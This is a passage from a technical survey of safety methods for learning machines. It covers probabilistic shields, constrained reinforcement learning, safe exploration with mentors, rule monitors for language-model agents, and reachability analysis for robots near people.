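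With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows an action only if its risk is at most twice the lowest achievable risk. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, the shield blocks every risky action, just as a classical shield does. An additive version allows an action's risk to exceed the minimum by up to a fixed amount.

*Threshold shields* like these can work well in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents near lava on a slippery grid, using shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shields kept the agents at a distance from the lava, with only a few violations. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

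However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. In one version, a robot faces three dangers in a row, each with a 10% risk. It can avoid each of the first two by taking a detour, but it cannot avoid the third. If the limit on total risk is 20%, the robot may skip one detour, for a total of 19%, but not both, for a total of 27.1%.

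At each of the first two dangers, skipping the detour raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A δ-shield therefore either blocks both shortcuts, although one would be acceptable, or allows both and lets the risk exceed the limit. To do better, a shield has to keep track of what the robot has already done.

### Why no shield can have both properties

Even a shield with perfect memory cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive when some risk is acceptable. Heck and colleagues proved that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both properties.

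Suppose a hospital sends a robot to the east ward or the west ward, each with probability 0.5. On the way to either ward, the robot can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a 2% risk of hitting someone. The risk limit is 1% per trip.

| Policy | Risk per trip | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the east, detour in the west | 1% | yes |
| Detour in the east, shortcut in the west | 1% | yes |
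| Shortcut in both | 2% | no |

To leave the first policy alone, a maximally permissive shield must allow the shortcut in the east, and to leave the second alone, it must allow the one in the west. It then never interferes with the third policy either, because the robot goes to only one ward on each trip and the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other. To be safe, the shield has to block at least one of the shortcuts, which interferes with a safe policy.

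The paper's proof has the same structure. In it, each shortcut ends in guaranteed harm and the limit is 50%. The classical shield avoids the problem because its limit is zero, so a shortcut with any risk is unacceptable whatever the robot would do in the other ward.

The theorem assumes that a shield receives only the history and the proposed choice. If the shield could also read the agent's whole policy, it could calculate the risk of both branches. That calculation is hard for a large neural network, and the result would become outdated whenever the agent learned something new. Another option is to make the agent declare in advance how it will divide the risk between the wards, and then hold it to that division.

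*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to contradict the theorem. It proves that its shields for robust MDPs admit every safe policy and no unsafe one. An ordinary MDP is a robust MDP whose probability ranges have zero width, so both theorems can hold only if their definitions of a shield differ.

### Choosing which risks to allow

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one property. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added:

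$$\text{added risk} = \sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr)$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to step $k$. Once a choice would push the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the hospital, taking the shortcut in either ward adds $0.5 \times 2\% = 1\%$, so the shield allows both shortcuts, making the real risk 2%. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one.

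A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It blocks both shortcuts in the hospital, because the robot might always take the shortcut in the other ward. This shield is safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

The *saturated* shields lie between these two. They are safe, but allowing any additional policy would make them unsafe. In the hospital, one such shield allows only the east shortcut and another only the west. Neither is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to choose which ward's patients bear the risk.

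Heck and colleagues build towards a saturated shield from records of the agent's behaviour. The *offline* construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices. For each choice, it computes the highest risk any policy could reach if the shield allowed that choice as well as those already accepted, and accepts the choice if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because accepting a choice of little use early on can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful one later.

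The *online* version starts without a log and builds the shield during operation. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if the calculation permits, allows it from the next trip on. This delay is essential. If the hospital's shield updated immediately, it would allow whichever shortcut the robot reached first, and the risk per trip would again be 2%.

The experiments used four simulated problems, three types of agent and three risk limits. Each shield's column in the table below gives the resulting risk, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

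| Problem and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive threshold | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Power management, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 1.0%; 79.2% |
| Large drone delivery, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 20.0%; 74.3% |
| Drone delivery, random | 20% | 96.2% | 0%; 72.2% | 5.2%; 83.9% | 0%; 72.2% |

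In power management, the threshold shield blocked nothing, and the risk was almost 48 times the limit. On the large drone problem, a threshold shield happened to stay within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield with a guarantee. For the random agent, the log added almost nothing to the classical shield, probably because the agent seldom repeats a history.

The online shield came close to the offline one in most cases. In the first row of the table, it allowed 53.8% of actions, with a risk of 16.0%. Even on the slowest problem, it could check about 700 actions per second, which is fast enough for many robots. Most offline shields needed about 40,000 construction steps to approach their final permissiveness.

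All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Other work, such as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns the shield's model from data.

### Several machines at once

One shield for a whole fleet has to consider every combination of positions. Five robots with 100 positions each have ten billion joint states. Giving each robot its own shield avoids this, but a shield that treats the other robots as opponents will often be too cautious.

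If a leading car might stop dead, the car behind must treat it as a wall and needs a gap of seven cells to hold speed 3. A gap of four is enough if the leader's shield guarantees that the leader never slows by more than one per step. If the leader starts braking from speed 3 and the follower holds its speed for one step before braking too, the gap shrinks by three cells before both have stopped.

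In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, each shield relies on a guarantee that another shield provides. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu report that Brorholt and colleagues use this reasoning to build independent shields for several agents under one overall safety rule, while Melcer and colleagues build separate shields for agents that cannot communicate. If one car has no working shield, the guarantee for the car behind it no longer holds. The reasoning also cannot cover a human driver, because nothing guarantees how the driver will brake.

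### Rule checks around language models

Since 2023, researchers have also put safety checks around agents in which a large language model chooses the actions. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), an early example, added a constraint module to an existing robot agent. More recent systems also cover software agents that call tools, such as a program that cancels a booking. Harm here usually means breaking a rule, and the designer must specify the rules and what each tool does.

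A check can advise the agent without blocking its action. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to check driving decisions that language models make from camera images. Under one rule, the car must slow down or stop if a cyclist is approaching in front. The system combines evidence from the last few time steps to detect developing dangers. If the proposed action breaks a rule, the system adds a warning to the prompt and asks the same language model again.

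On a set of recorded accident situations, this lowered the accident rate by an average of 32 percentage points across three driving models, with reductions ranging from 11 to 57 points. GPT-4o estimated these rates by judging the models' answers, so they are not counts of real crashes. The language model can ignore the warning, so the method does not provide the guarantee that a shield does.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, combine a check that can block actions with a plan verified in advance. For an airline's customer service agent, one rule says that the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. Another says that the amount of a refund must come from the reservation record, which prevents the agent from making up a figure. The system works as follows:

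1. The language model writes a plan as a graph of steps, with conditions that decide which branch to take.
2. A program verifier checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the language model gets an error report and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
3. While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. It blocks any call that would break a rule.
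4. After a block, the agent consults the plan for another way forward.

The monitor alone has the same limitation as the filter that blocks only immediate collisions. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read back any file it writes. A monitor that checks single calls cannot ensure this, but the verifier can reject a plan that omits the read. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns more generally that blocking single actions can leave the task as a whole unsafe.

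He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. They compared it with two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, and with NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each action. The table shows the share of tasks that the strongest of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed without breaking a rule.

| Safeguard | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
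|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 54.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 50.0% | 29.8% | 4.7% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. On the retail tasks, the other safeguards did worse than no safeguard. On the file and document tasks, the unguarded agent finished 30.2%, but broke a rule in more than half of these. Soteria roughly doubled the cost per task in the two customer service settings, because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. It more than halved the cost of the file and document tasks.

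In tests on the airline tasks with two of the smaller models, agents that had verified plans but no monitor still broke rules because they did not always follow their plans. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations.

The count of zero violations is less informative than the success rates, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. A correctly working monitor should always produce zero, even if the rules don't match what the airline wants. Language models drafted the rules, and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks. While auditing the results, they still found wrong or missing rules and corrected them.

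The same problem arises when a language model writes the description of a physical task. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tests whether language models can turn spoken-style commands into formal planning problems that account for physical safety. A classical planner then checks whether each problem has a workable plan. But if the language model leaves out that a pan is hot, the planner can find a plan that is formally correct but burns someone.

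## Learning about hazards without being harmed

A shield offers no protection from a hazard that its model leaves out. If nobody can write an accurate model in advance, the machine has to learn about hazards from experience. A reinforcement learning agent learns by adjusting its policy according to its rewards. It also has to *explore*, sometimes taking an action that does not look best, because that action might turn out to be better than the one that does. A common rule is to act at random on a small share of steps, such as 5%.

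Trial and error works well if the agent can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that much of the field assumes it can, by studying only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Other algorithms rely on someone putting the agent back at the start after each attempt, or *episode*. A robot without a sensor at the fork can find out whether there is a pit only by crossing the cell. If there is one, the robot learns this too late to use the information.

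A policy can be safe at the end of training even though the agent caused a great deal of harm while learning it. This may not matter in a simulator, where a fall hurts nobody, but the safety of the real machine then depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the agent trains in the real world, a fall during training can do real harm.

### Keeping average harm within a budget

*Constrained reinforcement learning* applies the constrained MDP from the section on accepted risk to an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to harmful steps, and the agent's policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

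$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, an agent incurs costs when it touches or moves hazards, leaves the permitted area or exceeds a speed limit (*SB-TRPO*, 2025).

*Lagrangian* methods subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$ that changes during training. The agent improves its policy for the current penalty, measures the policy's average cost $\hat{C}$, and updates the penalty with a step size $\alpha$:

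$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{C} - d)\bigr)$$

This is dual ascent, with measured costs in place of a model's predictions. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 60 and a step size of 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.35. It rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so the method responds to harm instead of preventing it. The method can also overshoot repeatedly. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated around the budget.

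*Constrained policy optimization*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to stay within the budget at every update. Each new policy maximises the estimated reward, subject to two conditions: its estimated cost must be at most $d$, and its average distance from the old policy (measured by KL divergence) must be at most $\beta$. The estimates come from the old policy's experience, so they are reliable only for similar policies. If they are exact, the true cost of the new policy satisfies

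$$C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\beta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the extra term is 14, so a budget of 25 guarantees only a cost of at most 39.

Both methods limit the average harm per episode. A robot that causes no harm in 99 episodes and 2,500 units of harm in the hundredth averages 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own step-by-step safety rule with this kind of limit by converting a budget of $d$ per episode into $d(1-\gamma)$ per step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 0.25 per step, which an agent would reach by causing one unit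 of harm on every fourth step.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. It used eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, and usually trained each method ten times for 500 million steps. It called a policy safe if its average cost per test episode was below 25. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method ended up safe on, and how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty it earned the highest reward on among safe methods.

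| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted at a fixed rate | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lagrangian with a damped penalty | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O, with a rising penalty | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS, with limited policy changes | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The plain Lagrangian method was safe most often but seldom earned much reward. P3O had the most wins but exceeded the budget on about three tasks in ten.

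These figures describe the finished policies. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the last four methods in the table exceeded the budget during training on the easiest level. In a task where a simulated human figure has to run without breaking a speed limit, all four methods finished within the budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training. P3O exceeded it by an average of more than 25 over all of training, which is more than the budget itself. Across the eight tasks, P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five and had the largest overshoot on seven.

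If the designer has a good shield, the agent can train with it in place. In Safety Gymnasium tests, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that this greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents did at least as well as those trained with constrained methods. Without such a shield, the agent needs some other way to judge an action before trying it.

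### Expanding a known safe region

One way is to assume that danger changes gradually from place to place. Suppose a rover tips over on any slope steeper than 30 degrees, the slope changes by at most 6 degrees per metre, and the rover's slope sensor can be off by 2 degrees. If the rover reads 10 degrees where it stands, the true slope there is at most 12. The ground is then safe for at least $(30-12)/6 = 3$ metres in every direction. In general, a reading $m$ with error at most $e$ shows that everything is safe within a radius of

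$$r = \frac{h - m - e}{L},$$

where $h$ is the danger limit and $L$ is the fastest rate at which danger can change.

The rover can drive to the edge of this circle and measure again. A reading of 22 degrees there extends the safe region by one metre, and a later reading of 27 degrees extends it by only 17 centimetres. The steps get shorter as the rover approaches dangerous ground, so it can map the boundary without crossing it.

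Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause developed this idea for MDPs in 2016, using a statistical model whose error bounds hold with high probability. Their agent also checks that it can return from each new state through states already classified as safe. Without this check, the rover could drive into a gentle hollow and be unable to climb out.

The method may miss good routes. If a safe plateau lies beyond a steep band, no chain of readings leads across the band, so the rover cannot establish that the plateau is safe. A cautious choice of $L$ also slows exploration. Doubling $L$ halves the radius, so covering an area takes about four times as many readings. If danger depends on ten quantities instead of two, doubling $L$ multiplies the number of readings by about a thousand.

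If $L$ is too small, the guarantee fails. With a true rate of 12 degrees per metre, the slope three metres from the first reading could be 48 degrees. A cliff has no finite $L$. The floor beside a pit can be flat, so the robot at the fork could read a slope of zero one step before falling in.

### Shields built from data

Smoothness lets the agent draw conclusions about places it has not visited, but a wheel that slips on one turn in fifty calls for repeated trials in the same place. From $N$ trials of an action, the agent can estimate the probability of each outcome. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within

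$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

of the observed frequency, except with probability at most $\delta_T$. A robust MDP built from these intervals contains the true MDP with high probability, and a shield that assumes the worst case within each interval is then safe for the true MDP as well.

The intervals shrink slowly. Suppose the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer wants a 90% probability that all the intervals are correct. Each interval can then have at most a 0.0001 probability of being wrong. If the robot slips 3 times in 100 trials, the interval for its slip rate extends up to 25%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the robot would need about 12,400 trials at the same observed frequency, and it would slip about 370 times. This is acceptable if a slip delays the robot by a second, but not if it makes the robot fall down a staircase.

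Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid new trials by using data recorded under an earlier policy. Their shield allows an action if, in the worst case consistent with the data, the agent can still achieve a probability above $1-\theta$ of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. They prove that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every action the shield allows also meets this standard in the real environment.

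The proof requires that the designer already knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, so the data supply only the probabilities. It also requires every state to have an action that meets the standard. In a state without one, the shield falls back on the actions that come closest to meeting the standard. Like the threshold shields described earlier, this shield does not count risks the agent has already taken, so the limit does not apply to a whole trip.

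Galesloot and colleagues tested two learning methods with and without the shield on four simulated problems, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded versions did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data usually avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In both cases an earlier policy had collected the data, partly by acting at random, and any harm it caused does not appear in these results.

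*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that collects its own data and, in the standard version, recomputes the shield from all of it every 1,000 episodes. At first, the shield classifies nearly every action as unsafe because it does not distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones. An agent that always obeyed the shield would keep to the first acceptable route and never gather evidence about the others. So on 5% of its steps, the agent ignores the shield and chooses at random from all actions. In two of the five test environments, agents that never ignored the shield failed to find better routes.

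In one environment, the agent earns rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, 99.2% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, 3.9% were unsafe, and the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, a similar 4.5% were unsafe, but the average reward was 19.86, so imperfect knowledge of those probabilities caused more than half of the lost reward.

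The shield is meant to keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%, but in an aircraft collision problem the final risk was 8.3%. The agent had first found a mediocre route, and the shield kept it on that route because there was less data about the alternatives. The standard version of the shield also uses an estimator without a statistical guarantee. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality provide a guarantee, but they sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find enough acceptable actions.

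### An agent that must try everything

A more careful method of exploration might seem able to remove the conflict between safety and learning. Cohen and colleagues proved that none can if the agent has to meet a common standard of success. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate:

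$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Here $\nu$ is the environment, $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done and observed before time $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of its policy $\pi$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best possible value. The standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with the best value it can still achieve, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it.

The theorem says that for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers almost the highest possible reward forever, which the paper calls the "No Heaven" assumption. It works as follows:

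1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, such as standing on a ledge, and the agent tries jumping only a finite number of times.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one so far, but in which one more jump brings the highest reward forever. The agent's experience cannot tell the two apart.
3. In the second environment, the agent would keep missing this reward, so its value would never approach the best possible one. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.
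4. The agent must therefore jump infinitely often. If each jump destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

The argument from two look-alike worlds resembles the one about unavoidable dead ends, but its conclusion applies to any real environment that meets the assumption, not just to one an adversary designed.

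The No Heaven assumption is hard to dispute for a robot in a warehouse, and every asymptotically optimal agent in the literature at the time tried everything even without it. The idea that an agent loses something when an event "becomes inaccessible" is easier to question. Formally, an event becomes inaccessible when the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself *incapacitated*, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have that power. But they accept that the word does not suit a chess program, and fencing off every ledge also makes jumping inaccessible without making the robot much less useful.

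The theorem also sets no deadline. An agent could meet the standard with its dangerous experiments spaced so far apart that it wears out before the first one.

The argument depends mainly on the demand for success in *every* computable environment, including one where jumping off the ledge leads to paradise. A designer can drop this demand. An agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior may then stop exploring, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until it switches permanently to 1 at an unknown step, and there is an even chance that it never switches. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 in their calculation, which is better than 0.5. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will never switch is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455,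 so the agent does better to stick with the first action, even though this means it will never get the larger reward if the switch comes at step 101.

The result is a reason not to make asymptotic optimality the goal for machines in dangerous places. Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent should instead do at least as well as a mentor in the long run, and their agent *Mentee* meets this goal. Mentee never explores by itself. It sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability that it defers falls to zero over time. However, Mentee is idealised, because it has to weigh all computable environments by Bayes' rule.

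### Asking for help

If there are finitely many states, an agent can limit itself in each state to actions it has seen a mentor take there. Kosoy used this rule in 2019. A real robot almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so it has to decide when an earlier demonstration still applies.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem without assigning probabilities to possible worlds. At each of $T$ steps, the agent observes a situation $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

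*Local generalisation* is the assumption that if two situations are a distance $D$ apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L \times D$. Even under this assumption, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero as $T$ grows, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be perfectly safe.

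A numerical example shows why. Let situations be random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the neighbouring sections give no clue to which. With $L = 1$, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

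The example is hard because the agent learns nothing about the next section from an answer in this one. Suppose instead that the mentor always brakes when an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. The agent does not know the distance, but it can narrow it down with every answer. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent knows a *learnable* class of policies that includes the mentor's, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks can approach zero. A class is learnable here if its *VC dimension* is finite and the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of two actions. For the braking rule it is one, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. A stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*, is enough even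 if an adversary chooses the situations.

To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor what to do at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. To limit the harm each mistake can do, it also checks before acting whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not.

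### From avoiding catastrophe to doing a job

The 2024 model requires only that an agent avoid catastrophe, even if it never delivers a parcel. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with rewards, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the total rewards the agent and the mentor would earn if each acted separately for $T$ steps from the same starting state. If the agent enters a trap at the first step and the mentor does not, this comparison counts the reward the agent loses on every step it then spends there, whereas asymptotic optimality would not.

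The proof divides the agent's loss of reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Their sum is at most $T+1$ times the regret in the earlier problem, with that regret measured as a sum of risks instead of a product. Since that regret approaches zero, the average loss per step does too. The agent therefore comes to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

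The agent may take a very long time to start asking less often. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the share falls to 10% after $10^{2n+2}$ steps.

| Numbers describing a state | Steps | Time at ten decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | 17 minutes |
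| 3 | $10^8$ | 116 days |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | 32 trillion years |

This happens because the number of separate neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of quantities, which also slows the rover's exploration. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

### How good the mentor has to be

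The guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor. If a mentor causes a catastrophe on one step in a million, it has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where none exists. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent has to act. A surgeon supervising a slow procedure might meet these requirements, but a backup driver who has been distracted for an hour probably would not.

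An agent can ask a mentor to veto dangerous proposals or ask what the mentor would do. A mentor who only vetoes interferes less with an agent that is already doing well. But Cohen and colleagues warn that people may not recognise a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous, even though they would never carry it out themselves. Asking mentors what they would do doesn't rely on them recognising the danger.

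Local generalisation also depends on how cautious the mentor is. Suppose a robot moves half a metre at a time towards a cliff. If the mentor stops only when less than 0.6 metres remain, the answer "go forward" is safe at 0.6 metres and fatal at 0.5, so $L$ must be at least 10 per metre. If the mentor stops at 1.5 metres, an $L$ of 1 per metre can be enough. A cautious mentor makes it safer to reuse an answer nearby, even at a cliff, where danger itself changes too abruptly to satisfy the smoothness assumption.

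The local generalisation assumption fails if the agent's description of a situation leaves out details that affect the risk. Two floor cells that look identical to a robot are at distance zero, even if one hides a pit and the mentor can tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues compare X-rays of two patients, one with a spot measuring 3 millimetres and the other with a spot measuring 3.1. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and a good description would place the two cases far apart. Their agent does not need to know $L$ or have the full description, but it needs a perfect measure of how far the current state is from those it has asked about. In practice, that means recognising every unfamiliar situation as unfamiliar, which remains an open problem. Without local generalisation, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and no algorithm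 can guarantee safety while asking for help less and less often, even if the class of policies is learnable.

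## Bounding what a person could do

A mentor can show an agent how to behave near a cliff, but cannot tell it what a stranger on the pavement will do in the next second. The stranger's physical limits are more certain, since nobody runs faster than about 12 metres per second and neither a runner nor a car can change speed instantly. A planner can work from such limits alone, or also assume that people obey certain traffic rules, and keep the robot away from everywhere the person could be.

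### Reachable sets

A person's *reachable set* contains all the positions they could occupy at a given time under the assumed limits. If the only limit is a top speed of 2 m/s, the set is a disc whose radius grows by two metres every second. After four seconds it covers about 200 square metres, so a robot that avoids whole reachable sets can freeze in a crowd.

Limiting how fast a person can accelerate shrinks the set of positions they could reach. If someone is walking at 1.5 m/s and cannot accelerate in any direction by more than 2 m/s², then one second later they must be within a metre of the point 1.5 metres ahead of where they started. For drivers, assuming that they follow traffic rules, such as staying in their lanes, shrinks the set further. Each added limit gives the robot more room to move, but it is also another assumption that could be wrong.

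*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the *forward reachable set* as every state that an agent starting in a set $X_0$ could reach at any time up to $T$. A planner that keeps a separate set for each moment has more freedom, because the robot may cross a spot before the person could get there.

If the robot's view is blocked, the calculation has to start from every position where someone could be hiding. The set of these positions is called the belief support, and the robot can shrink it by remembering what it has seen. If a driveway was empty a second ago and nobody moves faster than 3 m/s, anyone in it now must be within 3 metres of a place that was out of sight.

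### When a collision is inevitable

Roboticists call a state an *inevitable collision state* if the robot will hit something whatever it does. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general term *inevitable failure set*.

For a car facing a wall, an inevitable collision state is the same as a losing state, but with people the two can differ. If a car is driving at 17 mph and someone is standing at the kerb three metres ahead, the car is in a losing state, because it could not stop in time if the person stepped out. But the person will probably stay put, so a collision is inevitable only if we assume that they will step out.

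### The pursuit game

A fixed reachable set does not account for the robot's ability to respond to what a person does. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* does, by treating the encounter as a pursuit game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one. The person may have no such intention, but a robot that can escape a determined pursuer can also escape someone who is merely careless.

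Let $x$ be the joint state of the robot and the person, $u$ the robot's control and $d$ the person's. The state changes at the rate $f(x,u,d)$. A function $\ell(x)$ measures the safety margin, such as the distance left before contact, and is zero or negative in a collision. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that will occur between time $t$ and the end of the game at $T$ if both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies

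$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\nabla V(x,t)\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0, \qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x).$$

The first term ensures that $V$ never exceeds the present margin, since the minimum includes the present moment. The second describes how $V$ changes while the smallest margin is still to come. The robot chooses $u$ to raise $V$ as fast as possible, and the person, who sees that choice, picks the $d$ that lowers it most. At least one of the two terms is always zero. Wherever $V$ is zero or negative, the robot is in a losing state for the period up to $T$. The equation is the continuous counterpart of the minimax calculation for nondeterministic problems.

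Consider a robot backing away from a person in a long corridor. The robot moves at up to 1 m/s, the person at up to 1.5, and they touch when the gap $x$ falls to half a metre. With both at full speed, the gap closes by half a metre per second, so

$$V(x,t) = x - 0.5 - 0.5\,(T-t).$$

The robot is guaranteed to avoid contact for four seconds only if the gap starts out larger than 2.5 metres. No gap is large enough to guarantee this indefinitely for a robot slower than a pedestrian, so designers often settle for a weaker guarantee that the robot will be standing still before anyone could reach it.

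The usual way to solve the equation is on a grid, which needs a point for every combination of values. With 100 values per variable, two variables take 10,000 points and six take a trillion. A car and one pedestrian already need about six variables: the pedestrian's relative position and velocity (two numbers each) and the car's speed and heading. Derajić reports that grid methods stop being practical at around that number, and a second pedestrian would add four more.

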